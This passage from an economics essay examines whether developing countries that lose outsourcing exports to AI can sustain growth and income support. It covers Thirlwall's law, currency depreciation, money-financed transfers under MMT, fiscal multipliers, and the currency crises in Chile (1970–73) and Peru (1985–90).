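### Are services better than goods?

Ricardo Araujo and Gilberto Lima applied the law sector by sector in 2007. In their version, a country can raise its growth limit by moving into products that foreigners buy much more of as they get richer, even if each product's income elasticity stays the same. Later research found that several Asian economies had done this between 1962 and 2006, while most of the Latin American economies studied had not.

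*A Thirlwall's Law Application to International Trade in Services* (Amado, 2023) estimates elasticities for services using data on 90 countries from 1996 to 2019. The "modern" services category includes computing, finance and business services, so it covers most outsourcing.

| | Rise in exports for each 1% rise in world income |
|---|---|
| Modern services | 2.5% |
| Travel | 2.0% |
| Transport | 1.9% |
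| Other services | 1.8% |

By these estimates, AI threatens the services exports that have grown fastest as the world got richer. A country that could move all its outsourcing workers into tourism would lose fairly little growth, though finding enough tourists would be hard. In the example above, growth in services exports would fall from 8% to about 6.6%, and the limit on the country's overall growth would fall from 3.7% to 3.4%.

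The 2.5 figure probably overstates the effect of world income. World income rose in the same years that the internet made it cheap to run a call centre abroad, and Amado's export equations do not separate the two effects. Foreign clients may buy less outsourcing in the 2030s even if they get richer.

Strength in services has also been a poor predictor of growth. Countries with a higher ratio of export to import elasticities in services tended to grow more slowly, partly because many of them, such as Switzerland and the Netherlands, were already rich.

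### How well does the law fit?

Thirlwall first tested the law on rich countries after the Second World War. British exports grew by 4.1% a year between 1951 and 1973, and the country's income elasticity of demand for imports was 1.51, which gives a growth limit of 2.7%, the same as actual growth. Italy's limit was 5.2%, and it grew by 5.1%. Japan grew by 9.5%, well below its limit of 12.5%, and built up a large surplus. The rank correlation between predicted and actual growth was 0.89 for this period and 0.76 for a second dataset covering 1953 to 1976.

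A rank correlation only measures whether countries come in the right order, so Peter McGregor and Kim Swales tried a stricter test in 1985. They checked whether predicted and actual growth were equal on average across countries, and Thirlwall's law failed. Thirlwall replied that the test needs data on the whole world, because a few countries with large surpluses, such as Japan, can skew the result even if every other country is at its limit.

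McCombie (2011), in *Criticisms and defences of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model*, prefers to test countries one at a time by calculating the elasticity that would make the law hold exactly for a country and checking whether it differs significantly from the estimated one. For most countries, the difference is not significant. But a country can pass simply because its elasticity is hard to estimate precisely.

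By 2011, Thirlwall could list dozens of studies of the law, and he wrote that the vast majority supported it. But Podkaminer, in *"Thirlwall's Law" reconsidered*, found from data on 59 countries between 1960 and 2012 that the law may not hold for the "decisive majority" of them.

Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Dávila-Fernández and Sordi (2024), in *Thirlwall's law*, model an economy that can temporarily grow faster than the limit set by its exports because foreigners lend to it. Imports grow faster than exports until lenders hold back. Firms then cut production and investment, which closes the trade deficit and lets growth resume. Growth fluctuates around the limit without settling there. A government in such an economy could pay for generous income support for several years and then have to cut it during a slump.

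### Is the law just arithmetic?

Over several decades, most countries' exports and imports grow at similar rates. Suppose both grow by 6% a year while income grows by 4%. Dividing import growth by income growth gives an "elasticity" of 1.5. Thirlwall's law then predicts income growth by dividing export growth by 1.5, which gives the 4% we started with. The law would fit perfectly without explaining why income grew by 4%.

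McCombie raised this objection in 1981 and has since answered it. The elasticity in the law has to come from an import equation that also includes relative prices. If imports grew quickly because they became cheaper, the price terms should account for part of that growth, and the estimated elasticity would be below 1.5. The law would then give the wrong answer, so it can fail. McCombie supports this argument with simulations in *Why Thirlwall's Law Is Not a Tautology*.

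The theory therefore survives, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Blecker (2023), in *The debate over 'Thirlwall's law'*, reports the criticism that most tests show only that exports and imports grow at similar rates. *Thirlwall's law is not a tautology, but some empirical tests of it nearly are* finds that this criticism applies to US data but not to Mexican data.

A better test is to see whether income or relative prices change when trade is out of balance. José Antonio Alonso and Carlos Garcimartín ran this test on ten rich countries, using data from 1965 to 1994. They found that income responded and relative prices did not, as Thirlwall's law assumes. Later studies of Ireland, Spain and Portugal found the same, but none of these countries is poor.

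### Does growth cause exports?

In 1989, Paul Krugman found much the same pattern as Thirlwall but argued that the causation ran the other way. A fast-growing country makes more kinds of products and so finds more customers abroad, and this growth produces the high income elasticity measured for its exports. Krugman thought it "fundamentally implausible" that trade deficits could determine productivity growth, which explains most differences in growth between countries.

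McCombie replies that exports can raise productivity, because firms that sell more invest more and learn by doing. In manufacturing, each extra percentage point of output growth tends to come with about half a point of extra productivity growth. McCombie adds that if Krugman were right, the United States would have a very high export elasticity because its economy is so large and varied, but it does not. Growing more coffee also does not make foreigners want more of it as they get richer.

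If Krugman is right about the direction of causation, firms that become more productive by adopting AI will develop new exports, and the country's growth limit will rise. Thirlwall warns that higher productivity "will merely lead to unemployment" if the balance of payments keeps demand from growing too. Both could be right about different industries. AI that helps a software company design products for foreign customers fits Krugman's account, while AI that lets a local bank employ fewer clerks fits Thirlwall's.

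Krugman's argument is less reassuring about the loss of outsourcing exports. If an American insurer replaces its call centre in Manila with AI, Philippine exports fall because of a decision made abroad, however fast the Philippine economy was growing beforehand.

Thomas Palley suggested another way to escape the limit. When factories and workers are idle, local firms can meet more of any new demand, so the import elasticity should fall until the country can grow as fast as its productive capacity. McCombie accepts that the elasticity moves this way over the business cycle. In Britain between 1961 and 1975, it rose to five or six in booms, compared with about two in the long run, and fell in recessions. But there is little evidence that idle capacity lowers the long-run elasticity. Demand support would therefore draw in fewer imports in a slump than in a boom, but this advantage would fade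 as the economy recovered.

### Can a weaker currency raise the limit?

A single depreciation can raise exports and reduce imports, but growth returns to its old rate once prices have settled. The growth rate would rise permanently only if the currency kept falling in real terms, meaning faster than domestic prices rise.

In the example, suppose the price elasticities of exports and imports add up to 1.5. Each 1% of real depreciation a year then raises the growth limit by 0.5 / 1.5, or a third of a percentage point. To raise the limit from 1.6% back to 3.7%, the real price of foreign currency would have to rise by 6.4% every year. After ten years, imports would cost 86% more relative to local goods. If the elasticities added up to only one, depreciation would not raise the limit.

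More recent research gives exchange rates a larger role than Thirlwall did. Blecker reviews studies from the past decade or so and concludes that a cheaper currency raises exports, especially of low- and medium-technology manufactures. The effects are small or insignificant for high-technology goods and raw materials. Dávila-Fernández and Sordi also cite evidence that developing countries with undervalued currencies tend to grow faster. One possible reason is that a cheap currency helps new industries get started. This would change the elasticities, so even a single depreciation could have a lasting effect on growth.

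### When the competitor is a cheap AI model

A cheaper peso helps outsourcing firms compete on price with call centres in India or Ohio. But even the 3.3-fold rise in the dollar calculated earlier would let them match AI that costs 30% as much as a worker only if all of a call centre's costs were in pesos.

Suppose an American client pays $12 an hour for a call-centre agent in Manila. Of that, $8 covers wages and other costs in pesos, and $4 covers software, equipment and other costs in dollars. AI can do the same work for $3.60. If the dollar rises by 25% against the peso, the peso costs fall to $6.40 and the agent costs $10.40. Even if the peso became worthless, the agent would still cost $4, which is more than the AI. The call centre could compete only by cutting its dollar costs too, and the price of AI keeps falling.

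The depreciation would save only the work that AI would cost between $10.40 and $12 to do. AI might cost that much when people have to check its answers. Some complicated insurance claims or medical billing could fall in that range, but probably few routine calls would.

Depreciation can even reduce foreign earnings. Clients may ask for a lower dollar price for work that AI cannot yet do, without buying more of it. If the hourly price fell from $12 to $10.40 and the number of hours stayed the same, the Philippines would earn 13% fewer dollars from this work.

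Amado finds no statistically significant effect of the exchange rate on exports of any of the four kinds of services. Prices for individual services were not available, so the study uses each country's general price level and could have missed a real effect. Still, it gives little reason to expect a weaker currency to rescue outsourcing. Tourism may not make up for the loss either, since the estimated effect on travel exports was also small.

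### AI could push exchange rates the wrong way

In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) use an IMF model of the world economy to estimate that AI would cause the currencies of rich countries, especially the dollar, to fall modestly in real terms against those of poorer countries. This would make Philippine and Indian exports less competitive.

Economists usually expect a country that becomes more productive to have a real appreciation, meaning that its prices rise relative to those abroad. If its exporters improve, they pay higher wages, other employers have to match them, and local services such as haircuts become more expensive. But Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity more in local services, such as health care and education, than in most traded goods. Rich countries are better prepared to use AI in these services, so the prices of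 the services fall further there. Wages still rise throughout the economy, including at exporters whose productivity has improved less, and the currency has to weaken for them to stay competitive.

The model leaves out most of what would happen to a country that loses its outsourcing industry. It has no unemployment, and it treats administrative and support services, which include call centres, as not traded between countries, so the Philippines has no call-centre exports to lose to AI. In reality, losing those exports would weaken the peso, probably by enough to outweigh the modest strengthening effect that Cerutti and colleagues describe. The gap between the model and reality might be smaller for India, because the model treats IT services as traded.

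AI would also make foreign customers richer. In the more optimistic of the paper's two main scenarios, AI raises world output by nearly 4% after ten years, or about 0.4% a year. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, the goods exports in the example would grow by about 4.5% a year instead of 4%. This would raise the growth limit from 1.6% to 1.8%, making up for only about a tenth of the growth lost when services exports stalled.

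Depreciation is most likely to help by making it easier for a country to sell other exports, such as clothing, furniture or simple machinery. In the example, goods exports would have to grow by 9.3% a year instead of 4% to make up for stalled services, although the required rate would fall as goods became a larger share of exports. West Germany, Italy and Japan increased their exports faster than that between 1953 and 1976, but world trade was booming and they already had large manufacturing industries. A country that has relied on call centres would first have to build factories, and it would need foreign currency to import the machines.

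## Can the government create the money for income support?

A government with its own currency and central bank can pay displaced workers without first raising taxes or finding a lender. It sells a bond to the central bank, which cannot run out of the country's currency because it creates it. The central bank credits the government's account with new money, and the government transfers that money to the workers' bank accounts.

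This fact is the starting point of Modern Monetary Theory (MMT), a school of economics that Stephanie Kelton, a former adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, has helped to popularise. Most of MMT's critics accept the fact but doubt that it helps much in a country that must pay for its imports in dollars.

### The case for creating money

Wray (2014), in *MMT and External Constraints*, argues that a government with a floating currency can afford anything on sale for that currency, including the labor of anyone willing to work for it. People want the currency because they owe taxes in it. On this view, unemployment is a waste that the government could end, and Wray thinks this waste matters most in poor countries, where about half the population may have no job or only casual work. Economists who favor modern monetary theory (MMT) generally prefer a job guarantee, which offers a public job to anyone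 who wants one, over cash payments.

They also want the currency to float. Under a peg, a government has to protect its reserves, and it often does so by tolerating enough unemployment to hold down wages and imports. Wray's example is Nepal, which pegs its currency to the Indian rupee. If Nepal raised wages, it would import more from India and lose reserves. With a floating currency, the exchange rate would fall instead. Wray thinks people usually exaggerate the resulting inflation, and he would use import controls to make the rich bear more of the cost. Real Progressives' *MMP Blog #35* is even more optimistic, holding that well-planned spending can bring a country close to full employment without depreciation or inflation.

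Fadhel Kaboub, an MMT economist who has written about Tunisia, offers a version of the theory that fits poor countries better. In *Modern Monetary Theory*, a 2019 interview with the journalist Fadil Aliriza, Kaboub blames inflation on dependence on imported food and energy. Higher interest rates in Tunisia do not change the price of Ukrainian wheat or Saudi oil. Kaboub would use a job guarantee to give unemployed people work in farming and energy production, so that the country needs fewer dollars in future.

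### The case that dollars are what is scarce

In *Monetary sovereignty is a spectrum*, Bonizzi, Kaltenbrunner and Michell (2019) reply that the world's currencies form a hierarchy, an idea they take partly from Daniela Prates and other economists. Investors will hold dollars at a low interest rate because they can use them almost anywhere, but they want a higher return for holding a currency near the bottom of the hierarchy. The market for such a currency is also thin, so when many people want to sell pesos at once, the price may have to fall a very long way before anyone buys. Wray writes that he has offered Mexican pesos and Turkish lira many times and always found a buyer, but a country has to sell far more of its currency than one person does to pay for its oil imports.

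Residents may not want the new money either. Many Argentines keep their savings in dollars, so new pesos can quickly add to demand for dollars. Wray has conceded that a government can buy less with its own money where people evade taxes and prefer foreign money. Bonizzi and colleagues complain that MMT does not explain how far such a government can spend beyond its tax revenue.

Vernengo and Pérez Caldentey (2019), in *Modern Money Theory (MMT) in the Tropics*, agree with MMT that nobody can force a government to default on debts in its own currency. They add that this is true whether or not the currency floats, and that a country with a floating currency still needs foreign fuel, parts and machines. In Latin America between 1980 and 2013, they count 22 cases in which a current account deficit of 7% of GDP lasted one year, 13 in which it lasted two, and only a handful in which it lasted longer.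 They also quote Gerald Epstein, another critic of MMT, who argues that floating rates do not fully protect developing countries from swings in global capital. A peg does not always slow growth, either. Mexico kept its peso at 12.50 to the dollar from 1954 to 1976 and grew faster than the rich countries.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wray says that a developing country probably cannot import all it wants, and that it will probably need capital controls and foreign aid. Bonizzi and colleagues think it sensible to produce more food and energy at home, but they doubt that a country can get there without a lot of foreign currency, because it has to import the tractors and turbines first. A farm programme also takes too long to produce a harvest once reserves are nearly gone. Kaboub recalls that in Tunisia's past debt crises, reserves fell to five or six days' worth of basic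 imports, compared with the IMF's threshold of 90 days.

### Where 50 billion new pesos go

In case B above, a country with an income of $100 billion loses $5 billion of outsourcing exports, and its outsourcing workers lose the same amount in wages. Suppose the peso trades at ten to the dollar and the government replaces the wages with 50 billion newly created pesos a year. The workers spend 30% of this on imports and the rest at home. The shopkeepers and landlords who receive that money then spend 30% of it on imports, and so on.

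| Billions of pesos | Spent | Of which on imports | Total imports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| People who sell to them | 35 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| People who sell to those sellers | 24.5 | 7.4 | 32.9 |
| All later rounds | 57.2 | 17.1 | 50 |
| **Total** | **166.7** | **50** | **50** |

As the government intended, the policy adds 166.7 billion pesos ($16.7 billion) to spending, exactly replacing the income the country would otherwise have lost. But all 50 billion pesos eventually reach someone who wants to exchange them for dollars, so the country is $5 billion short every year. Saving and taxes would reduce this shortfall, since money that people save or pay to the government is not spent on imports.

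One option for the central bank is to keep the exchange rate steady by selling its reserves to importers. Its $15 billion would last three years at most, and probably less, because people who see the reserves shrinking will buy dollars early.

It can also let the peso fall. If the price elasticities of exports and imports are 0.75 each, a dollar would have to cost 44% more relative to local prices, or 14.4 pesos, to close the gap without a fall in income. Because imports make up 30% of spending, the cost of living would rise by about 13% even if no local price changed. The workers' 50 billion pesos would then buy only what 44 billion bought before.

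But local prices would also rise, as bus companies paid more for diesel and workers asked for higher wages to cover more expensive food. If local prices rose by 10%, the dollar would have to cost 15.8 pesos to have the same effect on trade, which would push import prices up again. Vernengo and Pérez Caldentey describe how this spiral of wages and exchange rates can get out of control. They also argue that a depreciation often closes the gap by causing a recession, because people buy less when their real wages fall and firms with dollar debts cut investment.

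The central bank can also raise interest rates, which encourages people to keep their savings in pesos but discourages spending at home. Cutting imports by $5 billion through lower spending alone would require income to fall by $16.7 billion, which would cancel the income support's entire boost to demand. The displaced workers would still receive their pesos, but builders and car dealers would lose customers. Creating money would then work much like a tax, but without a parliamentary vote on who pays it.

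### How much new money will people hold?

If the central bank does not sell dollars, the new pesos stay in the country and somebody has to hold them. Suppose people and banks normally hold cash and central bank deposits worth 10% of national income. In an economy that grows by 4% a year, the central bank can then create new money worth about 0.4% of national income each year without pushing up prices. To pay for support worth 5% of income this way, it would need inflation of nearly 60% a year. Inflation would have to be even higher once people tried to hold less of a currency losing value so fast. Idle workers would help at first, because output could rise instead of prices, but only until they were back at work.

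The central bank can avoid some of the inflation by paying banks interest to hold the extra money. The government then in effect owes the banks a growing short-term debt. If the interest rate is 8% and national income in pesos also grows by 8% a year, five years of support would leave a debt of 25% of national income. The interest would cost about 2% of national income a year, or a tenth of tax revenue in a country that collects 20% of national income in tax. The government could always pay this interest in new pesos. Vernengo and Pérez Caldentey see the limit as political, because the interest goes mainly to banks, companies and wealthy people.

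### What idle workers can and cannot supply

Creating money is safer if many people are out of work. When displaced workers spend their 35 billion pesos within the country, hairdressers, nurseries and repair shops can hire unemployed people to meet the demand instead of raising prices.

Idle workers can do much less to increase the supply of diesel or insulin. A nursery can hire another carer tomorrow, but a refinery or drug factory takes years to build and needs imported equipment, and usually imported crude oil or ingredients. People also keep buying fuel and medicine when prices rise, so the peso has to fall further to save the same number of dollars. Vernengo and Pérez Caldentey note that a country can more easily do without imported consumer goods than without the imported parts and machines its factories need. If those parts and machines run short, more people lose their jobs.

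A job guarantee has the same problem as cash unless the work saves or earns foreign currency, because people would spend part of their public wages on imports too. In the example, a programme that pays $5 billion in wages would have to replace $5 billion of imports to leave no external gap. Kaboub's farms and energy projects might replace some of those imports after a few years. Public jobs in childcare would be useful for other reasons, but they would save little foreign currency.

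### When firms' AI bills are in dollars

Replacing workers with imported AI also makes firms' costs more sensitive to the exchange rate. A bank that pays its clerks in pesos has the same wage bill after a depreciation, at least until wages rise in response. If it has replaced them with a foreign AI service, its costs in pesos rise as soon as the peso falls.

Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, build this into a model of inflation. Their firms rent AI capital, meaning specialised chips, data centres and model weights, from abroad. In percentage terms, the effect on a firm's costs is

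change in costs = AI's share of costs × (rise in the real price of foreign currency + change in AI's price abroad − improvement in AI).

Firms pass this on gradually, because each changes its prices only about once a year on average. The model uses mostly American data, so it is a better guide to how this works than to how large the effect would be in Kenya or Peru. AI fees would have the same effect as rented chips.

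If AI makes up 10% of a bank's costs, a 44% rise in the dollar raises its total costs by 4.4%. With AI fees worth 1.5% of national income, as in case A, the same rise would add about 0.7% to costs across the whole economy through AI fees, compared with 13% through ordinary imports.

The other terms in the formula can also offset a depreciation. If quality-adjusted AI prices kept falling by 80% every two years, the decline would cancel out a 44% rise in the dollar in under six months. But AI would still be much cheaper than clerks, so the country would need almost as many dollars to pay for it, and other imports would have to fall by more.

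In the model, costs rise while output falls. If the central bank raised interest rates, it would restrain prices but put more people out of work.

### What extra spending has done to output

A fiscal multiplier is the change in output for each extra dollar of government spending. In *How big (small?) are fiscal multipliers?*, Ilzetzki, Mendoza and Végh (2013) estimate it for 44 countries, 24 of them developing, using quarterly data from as early as 1960 to 2007. Because a slump can also change spending, they assume that governments need at least three months to react to economic news. They therefore treat a jump in spending within a quarter that earlier data do not predict as a cause of changes in output.

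| | Long-run multiplier |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 0.66 |
| Developing countries | −0.63 (not significant) |
| Fixed exchange rate | 1.4 |
| Floating exchange rate | −0.69 |
| Trade below 60% of GDP | 1.1 |
| Trade above 60% of GDP | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Central government debt above 60% of GDP | −3.0 |
| Public investment in developing countries | 1.6 |

All rows except the last are for government consumption, such as public salaries and supplies. With a fixed exchange rate, an extra dollar of this spending eventually raised output by $1.40. With a floating rate, it lowered output by 69 cents, although the paper's abstract describes this effect as zero.

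These results are a problem for MMT, which recommends floating exchange rates. The difference seems to come from interest rates. In the year after an increase in spending worth 1% of GDP, central banks with fixed exchange rates cut their interest rates by a total of 0.3 percentage points, while those with floating ones raised them by an average of 0.25 points. An MMT economist could fairly reply that central banks didn't have to raise rates, but the data cannot show how far their currencies would have fallen if they hadn't.

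The results also don't show that a peg is safe, because Ilzetzki and colleagues count euro-area countries as having fixed exchange rates. Belgium cannot run out of euros in the way that Nepal, which pegs its currency to India's, can run out of Indian rupees.

Unlike in the peso example, the study found that extra government spending in developing countries at first made the currency stronger in real terms, possibly because governments mostly buy local services, which pushes up local prices. Households buy more imports than governments do, so cash transfers may put more pressure on the currency and raise local output less than the study's multipliers imply. However, an earlier version of the study found larger multipliers in recessions, which suggests that extra spending would be more effective during mass unemployment.

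The Philippines is on the unfavourable side of all three dividing lines. Its peso floats, its trade is worth more than 60% of GDP, and its government debt is slightly above 60% of GDP. Its multiplier would not necessarily be −3, since few countries in the sample had that much debt and the estimates are imprecise. But the Philippine government should not count on income support to pay for itself through growth.

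### The bond purchases of 2020

When the pandemic began, many central banks in emerging economies bought bonds with newly created money, most of them for the first time. Investors had been selling these countries' bonds and currencies, so the purchases were a hard test of whether investors would tolerate money creation.

*Central bank bond purchases in emerging market economies* (Arslan, Drehmann and Hofmann, 2020) looks at programmes in 13 countries. It compares bond yields and exchange rates just before and after each announcement, leaving out announcements that came with a change in interest rates. On average, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points on the day. The currencies had lost about 1% against the dollar in the days before, and then stopped falling. The response was largest in South Africa, where yields fell by one percentage point that day and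 the rand rose by 1%.

Sever, Goel and colleagues (2020) also study 13 countries in *Effects of Emerging Market Asset Purchase Program Announcements on Financial Markets*, using daily data from January to mid-May 2020. They control for changes in local interest rates and for either global market fear or the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases. Yields fell by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points over six trading days, and again the currencies did not fall. The Fed's announcement also helped, since emerging-market currencies rose after it.

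Currencies had dropped sharply that spring, yet of the 13 countries that Arslan and colleagues list, only Turkey had inflation above its central bank's target. This supports Wray's view that depreciation need not cause much inflation, at least for a few months in a slump when oil is cheap.

These programmes were very different from permanent income support. Few central banks announced how much they would buy, and the announced amounts ranged from 0.1% of GDP in Korea to 2.8% in Chile, which bought only bank bonds. India's purchases came to 0.2%. Most central banks wanted to calm the bond market, and only Indonesia's said it aimed to help finance the government if the market could not absorb its bonds. Arslan and colleagues think investors stayed calm because the purchases had a clear and limited purpose.

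It is also unclear how much of the new money was meant to stay in circulation. Arslan and colleagues say that almost none of the central banks planned to withdraw it, but Sever and colleagues note that Poland took back a large part by selling short-term bills. South Africa's central bank governor warned that a lasting increase would be inflationary. The 2020 programmes show that a central bank can create money in an emergency without alarming investors, but not that investors would accept money creation worth 5% of national income every year.

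### Raghavendra's plan for India

Srinivas Raghavendra, an economist at the University of Galway, wants India to respond to the AI shock with more public spending, but not with new money or cash transfers. In *India’s Economic Problems aren’t About Currency or Gold* (The India Forum, 2026), he argues that the rupee fell partly because markets expect India to depend on imported AI while the rest of its economy stays weak. He expects firms that use AI well to push up wages, rents and other costs for everyone, while firms that cannot keep up hold down pay and put off investment.

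Raghavendra already sees signs of weak demand. Growth in consumption per person slowed from 6.9% to 3.8% in 2023–24, and private consumption fell to 56.9% of GDP, its lowest share in a decade. Companies with too few customers do not expand, so capital goes abroad and the rupee falls further. He wants the government to break this cycle by investing in housing, logistics and infrastructure, and by spreading AI tools that raise productivity on farms and in small firms. The government would raise the money by selling rupee bonds linked to the price of gold to households, since many Indians buy gold as savings.

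The multiplier evidence supports the choice of investment, which had a long-run multiplier of 1.6 in developing countries. India's trade is only about 45% of GDP, which also favours the plan, and its central government debt is slightly below the 60% threshold. The floating rupee counts against the plan, although the central bank often intervenes, and higher interest rates could undo part of the gain. The evidence does not directly test Raghavendra's claim that stronger demand at home would keep capital in India and support the rupee.

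The plan would help the balance of payments most by reducing gold purchases, because India imports nearly all of its gold. Suppose savers bought $20 billion less gold a year because of the bonds, and each dollar of public investment led to 40 cents of imports. The government could then invest $50 billion a year, about 1.2% of GDP, without widening the current account deficit. Higher farm yields could save more foreign currency, since India imports over half of its cooking oil.

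However, India has tried gold bonds before, with modest results. Between 2015 and 2024 it sold bonds equivalent to about 147 tonnes of gold in total, but it imports roughly 700 to 800 tonnes in a normal year. It stopped issuing the bonds after the rising gold price made them an expensive way to borrow.

Gold bonds would also carry the currency risk of foreign debt. Gold is priced in dollars, so if the dollar rose by 20% against the rupee, the government would owe 20% more rupees. It would not need dollars to repay the bonds, however.

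Building roads and houses would create jobs for construction workers sooner than for laid-off programmers and call-centre staff. Many of those laid off would still need income support, and the gold bonds would not pay for it, because Raghavendra reserves that money for investment.

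## What happened when countries short of foreign exchange expanded transfers and demand?

Governments short of dollars have often raised wages and benefits or cut taxes, and covered the cost with new money or debt. In Chile, Peru, Argentina and Sri Lanka this ended in high inflation and falling living standards. Brazil paid cash to 68 million people in 2020 and had no such crisis, although its budget deficit that year was larger than any that Argentina or Sri Lanka ran.

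### How a currency peg collapses

A currency crisis tends to come suddenly, even if its cause has built up for years. *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes a government that holds its exchange rate steady by selling reserves. The reserves shrink gradually at first. Then, usually well before they would have run out at that pace, people rush to buy all the remaining dollars, and the government has to give up the peg. *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (Krugman, 1999) traces the collapse in early models of this kind to a budget deficit that the government keeps covering by creating money.

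In the peso example from the previous section, income support paid for with new money drains $5 billion a year from reserves of $15 billion. The rush comes before the three years are up, because people know that the government will keep creating pesos after the peg has gone, and that prices will then rise fast. They will want to hold less local money, say 60 billion pesos instead of 100 billion, and exchanging the other 40 billion takes $4 billion. The rush therefore comes when reserves are down to $4 billion:

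time until the rush = (reserves − sudden demand for dollars) / yearly loss = (15 − 4) / 5 = 2.2 years.

If everyone waited until the bank had only $2 billion left, half of them would get no dollars at the old price, so each person has a reason to buy a little sooner than the rest. A rush after one year would fail because the bank would still have $6 billion afterward.

Balancing the budget does not completely remove the danger of a currency crisis. In *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, Maurice Obstfeld shows that a peg that could have lasted forever may break if enough people expect it to.

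### How foreign lending stops

A country can also run out of dollars without creating any money. Calvo (1998), in *Capital Flows and Capital-Market Crises*, studies sudden stops, in which foreign lending and investment halt or reverse abruptly. The imaginary country in the first section has a current account deficit of $4 billion a year, repays $2 billion of old loans and receives $5 billion of new loans and investment. If the new money stops, the country has to find $6 billion by drawing on its reserves or importing less. If imports fall by 25 cents for each dollar of lost income and prices don't change, income would have to fall by $24 billion, or almost a quarter, to cut imports by $6 billion.

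Calvo finds that shares and long-term bonds may protect a country, since their owners cannot demand repayment at short notice. In the example, if only $0.5 billion of repayments fell due in the year, income would have to fall by $18 billion instead of $24 billion. Foreign direct investment gives less protection than Thirlwall's view suggests, because Calvo shows that a crisis can happen even if it covers the whole deficit. There would then be nothing to repay, but income would still have to fall by the $16 billion calculated in the first section.

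The cause of a sudden stop in foreign lending may have nothing to do with the borrowing country. Calvo (2005), in *Crises in Emerging Market Economies*, argues that global financial conditions clearly played a part in the sudden stops that followed Russia's 1998 crisis. Brazil and Argentina lost lenders that year although neither traded much with Russia.

### Do governments cut spending when people most need it?

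Kaminsky, Reinhart and Végh (2004) studied 104 countries in *When it Rains, it Pours* and found that public spending in most developing countries rose in good times and fell in bad times. Foreign lenders also offered money during booms and withdrew it during slumps, and central banks in emerging economies tended to raise interest rates in bad times. These are correlations, and spending cuts may have deepened some of the slumps. But Kaminsky and colleagues also found that countries tightened budgets and raised interest rates when capital was leaving, as one would expect if governments had little choice.

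Some countries have since escaped this pattern. In *On Graduation from Fiscal Procyclicality* (2013), Jeffrey Frankel, Carlos Végh and Guillermo Vuletin found that during the 2000s, about a third of developing countries began to spend more in bad times, and that these countries tended to have better institutions. Chile is the best-known case. From 2001 it set its budget by a long-run estimate of the copper price, saved the extra revenue when copper was expensive, and in 2009 spent some of the savings on a stimulus worth almost 3% of GDP, including cash for poor families.

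The improvement has limits. By the IMF's count in early 2021, rich countries had responded to the pandemic with extra spending and tax relief worth about 13% of GDP, compared with about 4% in emerging economies and less than 2% in low-income countries.

### Chile, 1970–73

When Salvador Allende's Popular Unity government took office in November 1970, Chile had $394 million of reserves, enough for about five months of imports, and a foreign debt of roughly two years' exports. According to Larraín and Meller's *The Socialist-Populist Chilean Experience* (1991), the government planned to raise wages and public spending to put idle factories back to work, hold down inflation with price controls, and spend the reserves on importing whatever ran short.

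Central government spending rose by 36% in real terms in 1971. The deficit of the whole public sector rose from 6.7% of GDP in 1970 to 15.3% in 1971 and 30.5% in 1973, when the central bank covered 73% of it with new money. Benefits were a fairly small part of this. Social security payments rose by about 3% of GDP up to 1972, while subsidies to the firms that the government had taken over cost 9.5% of GDP in 1973.

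Chile's economy grew by 8% in the first year, unemployment fell to 3.8%, and real wages rose by 22%. Inflation fell from 36% to 22% because firms that feared a takeover obeyed the price controls. But reserves dropped to $163 million by the end of 1971, even though Chile had stopped paying its foreign debts in November, and fell to $62 million a year later. Inflation was 260% in 1972 and 605% in 1973. The government kept the official exchange rate too high, so exporters smuggled their goods out. Some goods cost five to ten times as much on the black market as in the shops.

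Inflation also widened the deficit. If prices triple between the time a tax is assessed and the time it is paid, the payment is worth a third as much to the government. Using data from 1950 to 1982, Larraín and Meller estimate that a ten-point rise in inflation added 1.2% of GDP to Chile's deficit, which the central bank then covered by creating more money.

Real wages in Chile fell by 11% in 1972 and 39% in 1973. Much of the second fall came after the military coup of September 1973, with real wages dropping by 30% in the last quarter of the year. But minimum wages had lost half their 1970 value before the coup, so Allende's policies failed the people they were meant to help even if we exclude the losses that came after it.

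Allende also faced problems from abroad. The price of copper, Chile's main export, fell from 64 to 49 cents a pound in 1971, and President Nixon had told the CIA to make the Chilean economy "scream". Allende complained of an "invisible blockade", by which he mainly meant a fall in Western credit rather than secret plots, according to an article in *Chile: The Balanced View*. With more credit, the government could have paid for food imports for longer, but it would still have had to stop creating money.

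Farms and factories were also struggling. Domestic wheat production fell by 43% between 1970 and 1973, as the government and farm workers took over estates, and wheat imports almost quintupled. Some economists consider this failure of supply the main cause of the crisis. *Inflation and the Corruption of Currency in Latin America* cites Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who stressed that Allende's government greatly expanded demand without being able to raise production. *Macroeconomic populism in Chile* (Espinosa and Véjar, 2025) instead blames lax policies in 1970 and 1971 for the boom and the crisis that followed. These explanations are compatible, since the extra money would have done less damage if farms had grown more food.

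### Peru, 1985–90

Alan García became president of Peru in July 1985, after years of austerity and debt crisis. At the end of that year, the central bank had about $1.4 billion of reserves, enough for roughly nine months of goods imports. Peru's foreign debt was ten times its reserves and more than four years' exports. García announced that Peru would spend no more than 10% of its export earnings on this debt, and eventually it stopped paying altogether.

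The government raised wages, cut some taxes, lent cheaply to farmers and gave poor people temporary public jobs. Daniel Carbonetto, an adviser to García, argued that if poor people bought more, factories with idle machines could produce each item more cheaply, so "the deficit is not inflationary, on the contrary!" The central bank financed much of the spending. It also lost money by selling dollars to favoured importers for less than it paid exporters for them.

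As in Chile, the policy seemed to work at first. Peru's economy grew by 12% in 1986, and inflation fell from over 150% to about 63% (Edwards 2019, *On Latin American Populism, And Its Echoes Around the World*). But the boom used up almost all the reserves by the end of 1987. The deficit stayed above 10% of GDP from 1987 to 1989, output shrank from 1988, and inflation passed 7,000% in 1990. Real wages fell by 40% over García's term. In 1991 Peru replaced its six-year-old currency, the inti, with a new one worth a million intis.

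Part of the inflation in 1990 came after García left office. His successor, Alberto Fujimori, freed controlled prices in August, and they rose almost fivefold that month. Peru was also fighting the Shining Path guerrillas, who blew up power lines and killed thousands of people.

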